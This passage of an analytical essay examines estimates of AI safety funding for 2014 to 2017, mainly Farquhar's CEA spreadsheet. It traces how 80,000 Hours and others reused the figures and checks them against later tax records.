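His forecast could also have been too low, because it left out a centre that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was about to open and the next round of grants that FLI had just announced. MIT's Media Lab had also announced a $27 million centre, but its plans were so vague that Farquhar mentioned it only as something that might help in 2018, when many of the existing grants would run out.

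## How much of the money went to technical research?

The rows labelled "Technical AI Safety" in Farquhar's spreadsheet add up to $4.65 million for 2016, or 71% of that year's total, and $5.67 million in the forecast for 2017, or 56%. The table shows funding by who did the work, in millions of dollars. All sums and percentages are calculated from the saved copy of the spreadsheet.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
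|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, including its technical FLI grant | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Other projects with FLI grants | 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| CHAI | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Technical rows | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.65 | 5.67 |
| All rows | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.54 | 10.07 |
| Technical share | 54% | 72% | 71% | 56% |

The subtotals in the CEA article differ from these by no more than $10,000, because of rounding.

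The figure of "about $10 million" therefore overstates technical funding for 2017 by more than $4 million. The forecast would reach only $8.1 million even if it counted as technical all of FHI's general budget, the new centres at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon that Farquhar put under ethics, and two projects at Duke and Harvard whose labels are debatable. By this tally, technical research never received $10 million in a year.

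Farquhar concluded that non-technical funding had not kept up with the field. That is true up to 2016, when technical spending was almost five times its 2014 level and non-technical spending had slightly more than doubled. His forecast for 2017 reverses the pattern, with non-technical spending rising by $2.5 million and technical spending by $1 million. But nearly all of the $2.5 million comes from CFAR, the two centres and FHI's general budget, which are among the least certain entries in the spreadsheet, so the technical share may not have fallen to 56% as forecast.

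### Who did the technical work

MIRI accounts for 40% of the money for technical research in 2016, the three companies for 34%, and the projects with FLI grants for 25%. These 20 projects, which exclude MIRI's, average $58,000 each for the year.

In the call for proposals for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the Future of Life Institute expected very roughly half the money to go to computer science. The spreadsheet fits this quite well. Its technical entries for 2016, at 37% of each grant, imply awards of about $3.4 million, a little under half of the $7 million programme.

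MIRI's plans support the suspicion that the tally includes some of its FLI money twice. In its winter fundraiser, MIRI (2015) planned to spend $1.825 million in 2016 and expected FLI grants to cover about $100,000 of that. In the next fundraiser, MIRI (2016) lowered the budget to about $1.75 million because it had taken on fewer new researchers than expected. Farquhar used this lower figure. Unless MIRI had changed what it included in its budget, the total includes the $0.09 million for its technical FLI grant twice.

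MIRI's other FLI grant doesn't have this problem. The spreadsheet lists it as $0.02 million for AI Impacts, a forecasting project whose earmarked funds MIRI kept out of its main budget. Farquhar labelled the grant as strategy.

### Testing the labels

Farquhar labelled the FLI grants based on their abstracts and other projects based on their websites. He thought he might have put some in the wrong category but that "the major chunks of funding are likely to be right". But two of those chunks, MIRI's main budget and FHI's general budget, each have a single label, although both organisations did several kinds of work.

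All of MIRI's main budget is labelled technical. In its plan for 2016, MIRI budgeted $850,000, or 47% of the total, for researchers' wages and benefits, $475,000 for administrators' pay, $250,000 for rent and other running costs, and $250,000 for workshops, retreats and similar events. If 47% also applies to the $1.75 million that Farquhar used, MIRI's researchers cost about $0.82 million. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) lists a development specialist, an office manager and a staff writer among the year's new staff. It also mentions work on an ethics initiative at the IEEE, an engineers' association, and a submission to the White House.

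That is a strict way to count. Researchers need offices and administrators, and Farquhar's rate of $300,000 for a company researcher includes overheads, so it is unfair to remove them only from MIRI's spending. Some of the retreats were for solving open research problems. MIRI also counted the salary of its executive director, Nate Soares, as administration, although he spent part of his time on technical research.

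The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) has the opposite problem, because its general budget of $0.70 million is all labelled strategy even though it also did technical research. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* lists technical AI safety as one of four core research areas, alongside macrostrategy, AI strategy and biotechnology safety. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on how people can repeatedly stop a learning system without changing what it learns. Owain Evans managed an internship programme in AI safety and machine learning, and FHI's researchers met with DeepMind's every week.

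The review does not divide FHI's budget by research area. Half of the general budget, $0.35 million, would have paid for three or four people at FHI's 2013 cost of roughly $100,000 per staff member. That seems a generous allowance for its technical work, especially as Evans also had an FLI grant, which is listed in a separate row.

The labels on the 20 university and small-institute projects are harder to judge. Eight of the projects deal with problems that people expect from very advanced systems. A Swiss laboratory, IDSIA, studied how to keep a self-improving system benevolent as it gains experience, and a Berkeley team studied how to align a machine's objectives with people's.

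The other 12, going by their titles or abstracts, are about making familiar kinds of AI system more reliable, secure, explainable or ethical. They account for $0.78 million of the $1.16 million in 2016. For example:

- The University of Melbourne planned tools for testing whether an attacker could manipulate a learning system, such as one that places advertisements or assesses credit risk.
- Georgia Tech wanted to predict when an image-recognition network would be wrong.
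- A Stanford team planned to prove that its implementations of several standard algorithms for reasoning with probabilities were correct.
- The University of Washington worked on ethical constraints for planning software.

All 12 are technical AI safety in the broad sense. They fit less well under Farquhar's rule, which required explicit work on existential risk from superintelligence. FLI prioritized research that would help even if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time, but it accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be important first steps. An FLI grant is therefore weak evidence that a project was mainly about superintelligence.

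Two other projects could also be counted as technical. Duke's is under ethics, but the team planned to use machine learning and game theory to build a system that makes moral judgements. Farquhar gave its subfield as "Value loading", the same subfield as the Washington project that he labelled technical. Harvard's is under strategy, but much of its abstract is about algorithms for systems in which many AI agents learn and interact.

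The next table applies these changes to the 2016 figure, in millions of dollars.

| Change | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Technical rows as Farquhar labelled them | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Remove MIRI's FLI grant as a double count | −0.09 | – |
| Count only researchers' pay in MIRI's main budget | −0.93 | – |
| Remove the 12 projects on familiar kinds of system | −0.78 | – |
| Add half of FHI's general budget | – | +0.35 |
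| Add the Duke and Harvard projects | – | +0.14 |
| Technical subtotal | 2.85 | 5.14 |

The low figure is a lower bound because it uses a narrow definition of safety and an accounting rule that applies to only one organisation. It is more reasonable to keep MIRI's overheads and the 12 projects, remove the double count and make both additions. That gives $5.05 million, slightly more than the total from Farquhar's labels, but it still includes his full $1 million for DeepMind.

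### The researchers behind the money

The Centre for Effective Altruism article gives headcounts for MIRI and the three companies at the end of 2016:

| Employer | Technical safety researchers (companies in FTE) | 2016 entry ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, main budget | 7 | 1.75 |
| DeepMind | 3–4 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | 0.5–1.5 | 0.45 |
| Google Brain | 0.5–1.5 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 11–14 | 3.35 |

In 2016, 72% of the technical money went to employers that together had the equivalent of only 11 to 14 full-time researchers. Farquhar called MIRI's seven researchers "research fellows", but one was an assistant fellow who had joined in September. The seven don't include Soares or MIRI's six research associates and interns.

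He gave no headcount for the projects with FLI grants. Their $1.16 million would have paid for at most about 19 people, assuming $60,000 each, a figure Open Philanthropy's staff considered too low even for a graduate student. Adding them to the 11 to 14 gives at most about 33 full-time equivalents, though more people probably worked on safety part-time. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours' claim that fewer than 100 people were working on the problem.

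DeepMind's late hiring makes a large difference to the technical subtotal. The three people who joined Orseau may have been Viktoriya Krakovna and Murray Shanahan, whom MIRI described as new DeepMind recruits, and Jan Leike, who moved there from FHI.

If Orseau worked on safety for all of 2016 and the other three started on 1 December, DeepMind had 1.25 person-years of safety research that year. At Farquhar's rate, that would have cost $0.38 million, compared with the $1 million he lists for DeepMind. Using the lower figure would reduce the technical subtotal from $4.65 million to about $4 million under his labels, and from $5.05 million to about $4.4 million under the more reasonable recoding.

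The change also moves DeepMind's growth into 2017. Farquhar lists $0.40 million for DeepMind in 2015, so on this assumption its spending hardly changed in 2016. It would have risen to $1.2 million in 2017 just by keeping the same four people for a full year.

Farquhar was more concerned about company pay. He estimated that a researcher costs ten times as much at OpenAI as at a lightly funded non-profit, which implies that the non-profit spends only about $30,000 per researcher. This could describe someone on a small grant, but MIRI's budget works out at $250,000 per fellow. MIRI expected a team of 13 to 17 to cost $3–4 million a year, or about $230,000 each, so the high figure isn't just due to the team's small size.

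MIRI's $250,000 and Farquhar's $300,000 for a company researcher both include overheads, so they are comparable, and the company researcher costs only a fifth more. Using MIRI's figure for all the company researchers would lower the 2016 total by about $0.27 million, less than half the effect of correcting DeepMind's start dates.

Spending can also understate growth. MIRI's budget rose by only 6% between 2015 and 2016. But it hired four researchers at different points in 2015, so its research team averaged about four people that year and a little over six in 2016.

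## Where did 80,000 Hours get its figures?

80,000 Hours published a figure in April 2016 and a fuller set in 2017. The basis of the 2016 figure is unknown. The 2017 set is probably based on Farquhar's tally, and if so, it adds almost no independent evidence about the size of the field.

### The 2016 figure

In April 2016, staff at 80,000 Hours wrote that total funding for research on the risks from superintelligent machines was well under $10 million a year. They did not cite a source, list the organisations counted or say which year the figure covered. They saw the main opportunity in philosophy, computer science and mathematics research on keeping an AI's goals and actions in line with what people intend. This is a little wider than technical AI safety because it includes philosophy, but it doesn't obviously include policy work or outreach.

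The phrase "well under" is a clue to the method. FLI had awarded about $7 million nine months earlier. Adding the $2.2 million for MIRI and FHI in Open Philanthropy's table gives $9.2 million, which is not well under $10 million. Spreading FLI's programme over three years, at about $2.4 million a year, lowers the total to $4.6 million, which fits the phrase. So the staff probably either counted money as teams would spend it or left out FLI's grants altogether. They may also have had no exact total in mind, since they gave only an upper limit.

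### Tracing the $9 million

The 2017 figures are in Robert Wiblin's problem profile, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), which presented the risks from AI as one of the most pressing issues of the time. Wiblin expected worldwide spending to "come to only $9 million in 2017", compared with $3 million in 2015. His summary table lists "$10m of annual funding" and a neglectedness score of 8 out of 12.

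The 2016 figure was for research. The next year, Wiblin used a wider scope, counting spending on "research and action to ensure that machine intelligence is developed safely". "Action" can include outreach and building the community of people who care about the problem. This is consistent with the Centre for Effective Altruism tally, which also goes beyond research.

Wiblin must have finished the profile after December 2016, because he mentions a review of donation options from that month. He probably finished it before the end of October 2017, because 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* quotes his sentence about the $9 million, and most of that article's references were retrieved that month. His phrase "will come to" also suggests that the year was not over.

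He cited footnote 4 for the $9 million figure. The website American Security Today reposted the profile with the footnote numbers but without the notes, so the link to Farquhar has to be inferred from the funding figures.

The $3 million for 2015 is the best evidence that Wiblin used Farquhar's figures. It matches Farquhar's $3.28 million, which depends on his assumption that FLI's teams spent almost nothing until 2016. Wiblin is unlikely to have made the same unusual assumption independently. If he did use Farquhar's figures, his evidence that the field was growing quickly, a threefold rise in two years, depends on Farquhar's timing of the grants.

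The $9 million figure is lower than Farquhar's headline forecast for 2017, which was $10.5 million. But without the $1 million guess for CFAR, the rows of his spreadsheet add up to $9.07 million (calculated from the saved copy). His article's table of spending by field, which has no amount for CFAR, comes to $9.09 million.

Wiblin could have got $9 million from either, and the second would have needed only rounding. This is a conjecture, but it explains both of his yearly figures with one source.

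Another detail in the profile makes it unlikely that Wiblin calculated the total himself. His list of places to work gives CHAI, the new Berkeley centre, "a budget of several million dollars a year". If he had added up budgets from that list, CHAI alone would have accounted for at least a third of the $9 million, leaving too little for MIRI, FHI and the companies. Farquhar's forecast gives CHAI only $0.5 million. Wiblin may have mistaken Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million pledge for something closer to an annual budget.

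A second possibility is that 80,000 Hours drew on Andrew Critch's total of about $9 million a year, which also came from Farquhar's data. *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment* describes a new initiative at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard as still to come, so Critch probably wrote it in early 2017, at about the same time as the tally. The initiative was presumably the Media Lab centre that Farquhar mentioned as recently announced.

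Critch's numbers don't quite match the saved spreadsheet. He counted 24 technical projects with a median budget of $100,000 and 20 related ones with a median of $57,000. His total of 44 is one fewer than the spreadsheet's 45 rows, and leaving out CFAR would explain the difference. But the spreadsheet labels 26 rows as technical, and 20 of them average only about $50,000 each in the 2017 forecast, so a median of $100,000 looks too high. He may have had an earlier version, or changed the labels and the timing of the grants to suit his narrower idea of the field.

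Wiblin could have taken the $9 million from Critch, but he would still have needed Farquhar's tally for the $3 million. Critch also used Farquhar's data, so the $9 million figure is about as reliable whichever source Wiblin used. Either way, the profile presented Farquhar's loose forecast as a plain statement about the year.

The $10 million in the summary table is most likely the $9 million rounded up. The spreadsheet's sum with CFAR included would also give $10 million, but 80,000 Hours rounded up the $9 million in its article on existential risks, where the table has $10 million for AI safety research and the supporting note quotes Wiblin's $9 million.

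### Fewer than 100 people

Wiblin attached the same footnote to another claim, that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. He introduced the figure with "we estimate", so it was apparently 80,000 Hours' own. Farquhar's article could have supplied only part of the figure, because the article gives headcounts for MIRI and the three companies but not for the whole field.

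The number of people could have been estimated from the funding. FHI's 2013 budget was about $100,000 per member of staff, and at that rate $9 million would pay for 90 people. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 for a company researcher, it would pay for only 30. There is no evidence that 80,000 Hours did this calculation, but it shows that $9 million in funding is compatible with fewer than 100 people. If both figures were right, each person cost more than $90,000 on average, including offices and administration.

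The claim is more plausible if it refers to full-time equivalents rather than individuals. Farquhar counted more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes, so two people at each, even working one day a week, would bring the number of individuals to at least 100. Wiblin did not define what he meant by people "directly working on the problem", but he probably did not mean to include every student or co-author on an FLI grant.

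In its article on existential risks, 80,000 Hours gives a much lower number, about 20 people working full-time on research similar to that in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that sets out specific technical topics. The two counts don't conflict, because the lower one leaves out strategy, advocacy and part-time work. It may also leave out MIRI, whose mathematical agenda was quite different from the paper's. The figure of 20 is close to the 11 to 14 full-time equivalents that Farquhar found at MIRI and the companies, but 80,000 Hours didn't explain where it came from.

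### The two comparisons

Wiblin wrote that over 100 times as much as the $9 million was spent on speeding up the development of machine intelligence, and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. These multiples imply more than $900 million for AI development and about $234 billion for biomedical research.

The first comparison looks cautious. Wiblin supported it with the same footnote as an earlier remark that "billions" were being spent on making AI more powerful, and even $2 billion is more than 200 times $9 million. The comparison may be based on *Funding of AI Research*, a page where AI Impacts gave provisional data on startups. Investors' equity deals with AI startups were worth about $5 billion in 2016 and had been growing by around 50% a year. That is more than 500 times the $9 million, or more than 800 times with another year of growth to match the year of Wiblin's figure.

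The $5 billion in startup equity deals is a poor measure of spending on AI development, whether or not Wiblin used it. Startups spend investors' money over several years, and much of it goes on sales and ordinary business costs. But it leaves out what large companies such as Google spend on their own AI research. If the startups put only a fifth of the $5 billion into developing AI, that would still be $1 billion, or about 110 times Wiblin's figure. "Over 100 times" is therefore easy to believe, though its exact basis is unknown.

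The basis of the second comparison is also unknown. If Wiblin rounded the ratio to the nearest thousand and the AI figure to the nearest million, his figure for biomedical research was between about $217 billion and $252 billion. This is plausible. The article on existential risks cites a UNESCO figure of $1.48 trillion for worldwide research and development in 2013, and $234 billion, the product of the two rounded figures, would be about 16% of that.

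The ratio also depends on the figure for AI safety. It would fall to about 23,000 with the $10 million from Wiblin's summary table, and rise to about 41,000 with the $5.67 million that Farquhar forecast for technical research. The higher ratio is arguably fairer, since the $9 million Wiblin used includes outreach and other work that isn't research. By using it, he made the contrast look smaller than he could have.

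A difference in definitions has the opposite effect. A figure for biomedical research normally includes all the work in the field, whatever the researchers' reasons for doing it. Farquhar mostly left out relevant research done for other reasons. If the $9 million is his, Wiblin was comparing all of biomedical research with only the part of AI safety research done for a particular reason. Including the rest would lower the ratio, but nobody had a budget for it, so it is impossible to say by how much. The ratio was 26,000, so even if the AI figure were ten times too low, biomedical research would still receive 2,600 times as much.

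### How the figure spread

The repost kept Wiblin's year and scope and left out only his sources. Other pieces changed more, including the article on existential risks and Sadoff's 2020 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, in which she argued that effective altruists were neglecting people who were already suffering in favour of a speculative threat. The table shows how the amount, year and scope changed.

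| Text | Amount | Year given | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, April 2016 post | Well under $10 million | None | Research on risks from superintelligent machines |
| Wiblin, main text | $9 million | 2017 | Research and action for safe development |
| Wiblin, summary table | $10 million | None | Not stated |
| 80,000 Hours, article on existential risks | $10 million | 2017, in a note only | AI safety research |
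| Sadoff | $9 million | None | AI governance |

The article on existential risks narrows the scope twice, from "research and action" to "AI safety research" in the table and then, in the paragraph below, to research to avoid accidents from AI systems. That last phrase describes technical safety, for which Farquhar forecast $5.67 million. However, the table's heading labels the amounts "highly approximate".

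The missing year mattered more as time passed. 80,000 Hours' staff revised the article after 2017 and added estimates from Toby Ord's 2020 book, but they kept the row with $10 million a year. A reader who didn't look at the notes would have mistaken a 2017 forecast for a current figure.

The same table adds a comparison between AI safety and the prevention of extreme pandemics, which is listed at $1 billion a year. 80,000 Hours concluded from this that AI safety was the most neglected of the risks, with perhaps 100 times less money. But the notes give three ways of counting the pandemic work. A broad definition gives $10 billion a year or more, and a narrower one gives the $1 billion in the table. The narrowest covers only efforts to prevent existential risks from designer pandemics, where the staff knew of just "a handful of experts".

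Farquhar's rule for AI, which required explicit work on existential risk, is closest to the narrowest of these definitions. If 80,000 Hours had applied that rule to both problems, it would have compared a handful of pandemic specialists with up to 100 people working on AI, and AI safety might not have been the more neglected of the two.

Sadoff changed the scope differently. She contrasted developing AI with "researching and shaping AI governance", and treated the $9 million as a budget for policy. This was probably a misreading, because most of the money in Farquhar's forecast was for technical work. She also gave the neglectedness score as 7 out of 10 instead of 8 out of 12.

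One of her objections to the comparison depends on this misreading. She pointed out that the cost of making good policy varies immensely, so $9 million might be enough, but this is much less relevant to a budget that mostly pays for computer science. She also argued that spending in a parallel field is a poor benchmark, which applies whatever the $9 million covers. The billions for AI development and the $234 billion for biomedical research don't measure how much money safety researchers could have used.

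## How far do the estimates agree?

Most of the differences between the estimates disappear after adjusting for what each author counted and in which year. But this agreement is weak evidence that the totals are right, because only Sebastian Farquhar counted the whole field and most of the later figures probably come from his spreadsheet.

| Source | Year covered | Figure ($m) | Scope | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
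| Open Philanthropy, 2015 | 2013 (FHI), 2014 (MIRI) | 2.2, by adding two entries | Everything MIRI and FHI did | Donations for MIRI, budget for FHI |
| 80,000 Hours, April 2016 | Not stated | Well under 10 | Research on risks from superintelligent machines | Not stated |
| CEA | 2014 | 1.75 | All explicit AI safety work | Spending |
| CEA | 2015 | 3.28 | Same | Spending |
| CEA | 2016 | 6.56 | Same | Spending |
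| CEA | 2017 | 10.5 | Same | Forecast of spending |
| Critch | One year, probably 2017 | 9, of which 5 technical | Technical and related projects | Probably spending |
| Wiblin | 2015 | 3 | Safety research and action | Spending |
| Wiblin | 2017 | 9 in the text, 10 in the summary table | Same | Forecast of spending |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | 2015 | About 7 | One grant programme | Planned awards |

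### 2014

Open Philanthropy's two entries, for MIRI and FHI, come to about $2.24 million, $0.49 million more than Farquhar's total for both. MIRI accounts for $0.29 million of the difference and FHI for about $0.20 million.

The estimates for MIRI differ mainly because Open Philanthropy counted donations ($1.24 million), while Farquhar counted spending ($0.95 million). Including other income, MIRI received about $1.35 million in 2014, so if that figure and Farquhar's are both right, it saved about $0.4 million that year. This is plausible for a charity that was hiring, especially as Farquhar puts its 2015 spending at $1.65 million. However, he took the 2014 figure from a September 2016 fundraising page, which is a weaker source than a set of accounts.

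The FHI gap is harder to explain. Farquhar's $0.80 million for 2014 is a fifth less than Open Philanthropy's rounded $1 million for 2013, and about a third less than £700,000 ($1.17 million at Beckstead's exchange rate). FHI's budget is unlikely to have fallen that much, since Wiblin credited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with more than doubling its funding and helping it grow from 5 to 16 staff between 2011 and 2015.

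Farquhar more likely counted only part of FHI's budget as AI safety, between two thirds and four fifths. He made such adjustments for organisations that focused partly on AI. But his only note on the source is "Conversation", so we don't know whether he used a share here or what it was.

MIRI's spending plus FHI's entire 2013 budget comes to between $1.95 million and $2.12 million, which is 11% to 21% more than Farquhar's total. That is good agreement for a field this small with records this informal.

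### 2015

The total for 2015 depends far more on when grants are counted than on who made the estimate. Farquhar's estimate of $3.28 million includes no spending by ordinary FLI grantees, because he assumed that they started work in 2016. Counting the grants when FLI awarded them roughly triples the total.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute planned to award about $7 million, but it later reported a total of $6.5 million for 37 researchers on its page about the programme. The higher figure is consistent with the roughly $7.2 million available from the planned first round and Open Philanthropy's contribution.

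Farquhar's spreadsheet provides a rough check. These sums are calculated from the saved copy:

1. The 33 ordinary FLI grants have entries of $1.79 million for 2016. Farquhar assumed that this was 37% of their value, so the full awards were about $4.84 million.
2. The Strategic AI Research Centre, the joint Oxford and Cambridge project, won another $1.5 million.
3. The three grants without a row in the spreadsheet were worth $0.32 million.

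The total is $6.66 million, which is between FLI's two figures and slightly closer to the lower one. FLI may have left something out of the $6.5 million, or some teams may have received less than it first recommended. Repeating the first step with the 2017 entries, at 31%, gives $4.95 million for the 33 grants instead of $4.84 million, so rounding makes little difference.

The University of Oxford's news release *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) separately confirms the largest award. It announced a £1 million grant, consistent with FLI's $1.5 million. According to the release, the money was for "policy and technical research", but Farquhar labelled all of it strategy. If half went to technical work, his technical subtotal for 2016 should be $0.25 million higher.

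Putting 2015 on an award basis means removing the $0.13 million that Farquhar entered for the Oxford and Cambridge centre and adding the awards. The total is then about $9.5 million using only the 34 grants he included, or between $9.7 million and $10.2 million using FLI's own figures for the whole programme.

If grants are counted in the year they were awarded, the field had already reached $10 million in 2015, two years before Farquhar forecast that it would. The next table shows the whole series, in millions of dollars, with FLI's grants and Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million for CHAI counted this way. The other rows are unchanged from Farquhar's.

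| Basis | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, as in Farquhar's rows | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.54 | 10.07 |
| FLI and CHAI grants in the year of award | 1.75 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 7.6 |

If grants are counted in the year they were awarded, funding jumps in 2015 and then stops growing. The 2017 figure falls only because the row includes no new awards for that year.

Even this version leaves out some very large awards. The Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and MIT's Media Lab announced a $27 million centre shortly before Farquhar published. Each is larger than any yearly total in the table, although only part of the money would have gone to AI safety as he defined it. The total for any given year would therefore depend largely on a few announcements.

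Farquhar's spending basis is better for judging how much work people were doing, although his assumption about when the grantees started is doubtful. Counting awards is more useful to a donor who wants to know how much money has already been promised. Wiblin's $3 million for 2015 makes sense only as a spending figure, since the FLI awards alone were more than twice as large.

### 2016 and 2017

The April 2016 figure from 80,000 Hours, "well under $10 million", is too imprecise to be much of a check on the others. It is consistent with Farquhar's estimates of $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, but it would also be consistent with half or a quarter of either.

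One spreadsheet can account for almost all of the 2017 figures, although their range, from $9 million to $10.5 million, makes them look more like separate estimates. Farquhar's headline forecast was $10.5 million, and his spreadsheet rows add up to $10.07 million. Critch's $9 million and probably both of Wiblin's figures come from the same data.

The technical part of Critch's total is $5 million, compared with $5.67 million in Farquhar's forecast. Critch wanted a narrower definition of the field, so one would expect a lower figure from the same data.

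The published figures are close together, which makes the forecast look more certain than it was. Some of the entries are doubtful. The sum of the rows would fall to about $7.8 million if it counted only CFAR's FLI grant, halved the spending of the three new university centres, and kept FHI's general budget at its 2016 level. With those entries unchanged, the sum would rise to about $11.5 million if each company researcher were priced at $500,000 instead of $300,000. A range of roughly $8 million to $11 million therefore reflects the uncertainty better than $9 million to $10.5 million, even before allowing for organisations that Farquhar missed.

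### Outside checks from December 2016

Two months before Farquhar published, a private donor who was comparing AI safety charities collected spending figures for three of the organisations in the tally. The donor's figures, in millions of dollars, compare with Farquhar's as follows:

| Organisation | Year | Donor's figure | CEA tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2015 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| MIRI | 2016 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
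| FHI, including the Strategic AI Research Centre | 2016 | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2015 | 0.10 | 0 |
| GCRI | 2016 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The MIRI figures match exactly, which suggests that Farquhar and the donor both got them from MIRI. The match shows that Farquhar copied the numbers correctly, but it is much weaker evidence of what MIRI spent, especially because 2016 was not over when the donor wrote.

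The FHI comparison is more useful. FHI gave the donor a spending figure of £1.1 million for 2016, which the donor converted to $1.38 million. Farquhar seems to have spoken separately with someone about the institute. If the £1.1 million includes all of the research centre FHI shared with Cambridge, Farquhar counted 87% of FHI's spending as AI safety, using the donor's conversion. At the average 2016 exchange rate of about $1.35 to the pound, FHI spent nearly $1.5 million and the share is about 81%.

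Either share looks high for an institute that also worked on biotechnology and humanity's long-term future. Farquhar may have counted nearly all of its broad strategic work as AI safety. If only half of the $1.38 million had gone to AI, the total for the field in 2016 would have been about $6.0 million instead of $6.5 million.

The Centre for Effective Altruism tally makes the opposite error with GCRI, a small institute that studies several kinds of catastrophe. It describes GCRI as the "main long-standing strategy center working on AI", after FHI and its research centre, but Farquhar entered nothing for GCRI until its FLI grant began. GCRI spent about $98,000 in 2015, some of it on other subjects such as food supplies after a disaster, so the tally omits less than $0.1 million.

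The donor had ties to the field too, having interned at MIRI in its early years and applied for a job at FHI. Representatives of MIRI, FHI and GCRI also saw a draft, which makes a serious mistake in their budget figures less likely, but they were checking figures about their own organizations.

Peter wrote about the field in the same month but gave no totals. He had the impression that donations from MIRI's usual supporters had stagnated while a lot of money was going to other AI safety organisations. Farquhar's figures fit this, with MIRI's main budget falling from half of all spending in 2015 to 27% in 2016, although it rose slightly in dollars. Peter's account is a general impression from someone outside the organisations, so it supports the direction of the change but can't be used to check the size of the total.

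None of these checks covers the companies. The donor noted that OpenAI had $1 billion in pledges but did not estimate what it spent on safety.

### Who drew on whom

Some of the apparent support for the tally comes from sources that reuse it. AI Impacts (2017) republished it, Critch used its data, and Wiblin probably did too.

Several people also appear behind more than one of the documents:

- Daniel Dewey had a part in FLI's grant round, Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, the tally and Wiblin's profile.
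- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh supplied the FHI budget in Open Philanthropy's table. Wiblin later used his work at the institute as an example of a good career.
- Niel Bowerman, an assistant director of FHI, is another of Wiblin's examples. Farquhar thanked him too.
- Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, held the FLI grant that appears in the tally under CEA. Farquhar revised the article on 7 February 2017 after receiving his comments.

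It made sense to ask these people, because they knew the organisations and could spot a missing project or a wrong budget. But consulting more of them would not have revealed something none of them knew about, such as relevant research at a university where they had no contacts. Farquhar thanked people for comments, help with the content or help gathering data, without saying who did what, so it is unclear how many of them checked the numbers.

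The company figures depend on even fewer people. The source for DeepMind's safety team is "Personal conversation with Toby", presumably the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The note for Google Brain cites informal conversations suggesting about half of one full-time researcher, including Chris Olah. Nobody else published a comparable estimate.

### How many independent measurements remain

Two partly independent estimates cover 2014. Open Philanthropy's staff compiled their table about a year and a half before Farquhar's tally, using different documents. Both relied on what MIRI and FHI reported about themselves, and neither includes a budget for CSER. But almost all the known work took place at MIRI and FHI, so comparing the figures for their two budgets comes close to comparing estimates for the whole field.

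Farquhar's count is the only estimate for 2015. The donor's figure for MIRI covers half of that count but probably comes from the same source. The FLI awards are well documented, but they don't measure how much work the teams did that year.

The 2016 total also comes from one count, with some support for its parts. The percentages are calculated from the spreadsheet:

- MIRI's main budget, FHI's general budget and the Strategic AI Research Centre make up 45%. The donor's figures offer a second look at these, although only the FHI figure seems to come from a separate enquiry.
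- The other FLI grants make up 27%. FLI published the amounts, but Farquhar assumed the timing.
- DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain make up 24%, and the evidence for them is informal conversation and a standard cost per person.
- The remaining 3% is for new centres, FLI's own activities and the Yale group.

The 2016 total is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of three unless Farquhar missed a large part of the field. An error of $1 million or more is quite possible, because a few wrong guesses about company researchers and FHI's share of AI work would produce one.

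For 2017 there is only Farquhar's forecast, since Wiblin's $9 million probably comes from the same data.

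## Do later records bear the estimates out?

Sebastian Farquhar's figures for MIRI were almost exactly right, and his forecast of about $10 million for 2017 was probably close for the organisations on his list. His figures for the companies can't be confirmed from later records, which don't separate safety from other work. He published the forecast a month before Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Counting all of that grant's first year as safety work would double the total for 2017.

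American non-profits report their income and spending each year on a tax return called Form 990, and the news organisation ProPublica publishes figures from these returns. The table compares those figures with Farquhar's entries, in millions of dollars. His entries for MIRI include its two FLI grants, and those for FHI include the Strategic AI Research Centre.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
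| MIRI, CEA tally | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.86 | 2.10 |
| MIRI, total spending | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 2.12 |
| CFAR, CEA tally | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| CFAR, total spending | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.31 | 1.80 |
| OpenAI, CEA tally | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI, total spending | – | – | 11.24 | 28.67 |
| FHI, CEA tally | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| FHI, yearly spending as of March 2017 | – | – | – | about 1.23 |

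Only the MIRI rows compare like with like. The records for CFAR, OpenAI and FHI cover everything those organisations did.

### MIRI

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives MIRI's spending as $947,787 in 2014 and $1,652,563 in 2015. Both match Farquhar's entries to the nearest $10,000, which settles the doubt about his 2014 figure.

The next two years are a better test, because MIRI filed its tax returns for those years after he had published. His main entry for 2016, $1.75 million, was about $15,000 too low. His forecast for 2017, $2 million, was about $123,000 too low, an error of 6%.

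MIRI's 2016 return also supports the suspicion that he counted some FLI money twice. The return covers the whole organisation, so it should include work that FLI's grants paid for, but MIRI's three rows in the spreadsheet add up to about $0.1 million more than MIRI spent. For 2017, the rows come within $30,000 of actual spending, but only because the main budget grew by more than he expected.

He labelled all of MIRI's main budget as technical research. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016 divides its spending as follows:

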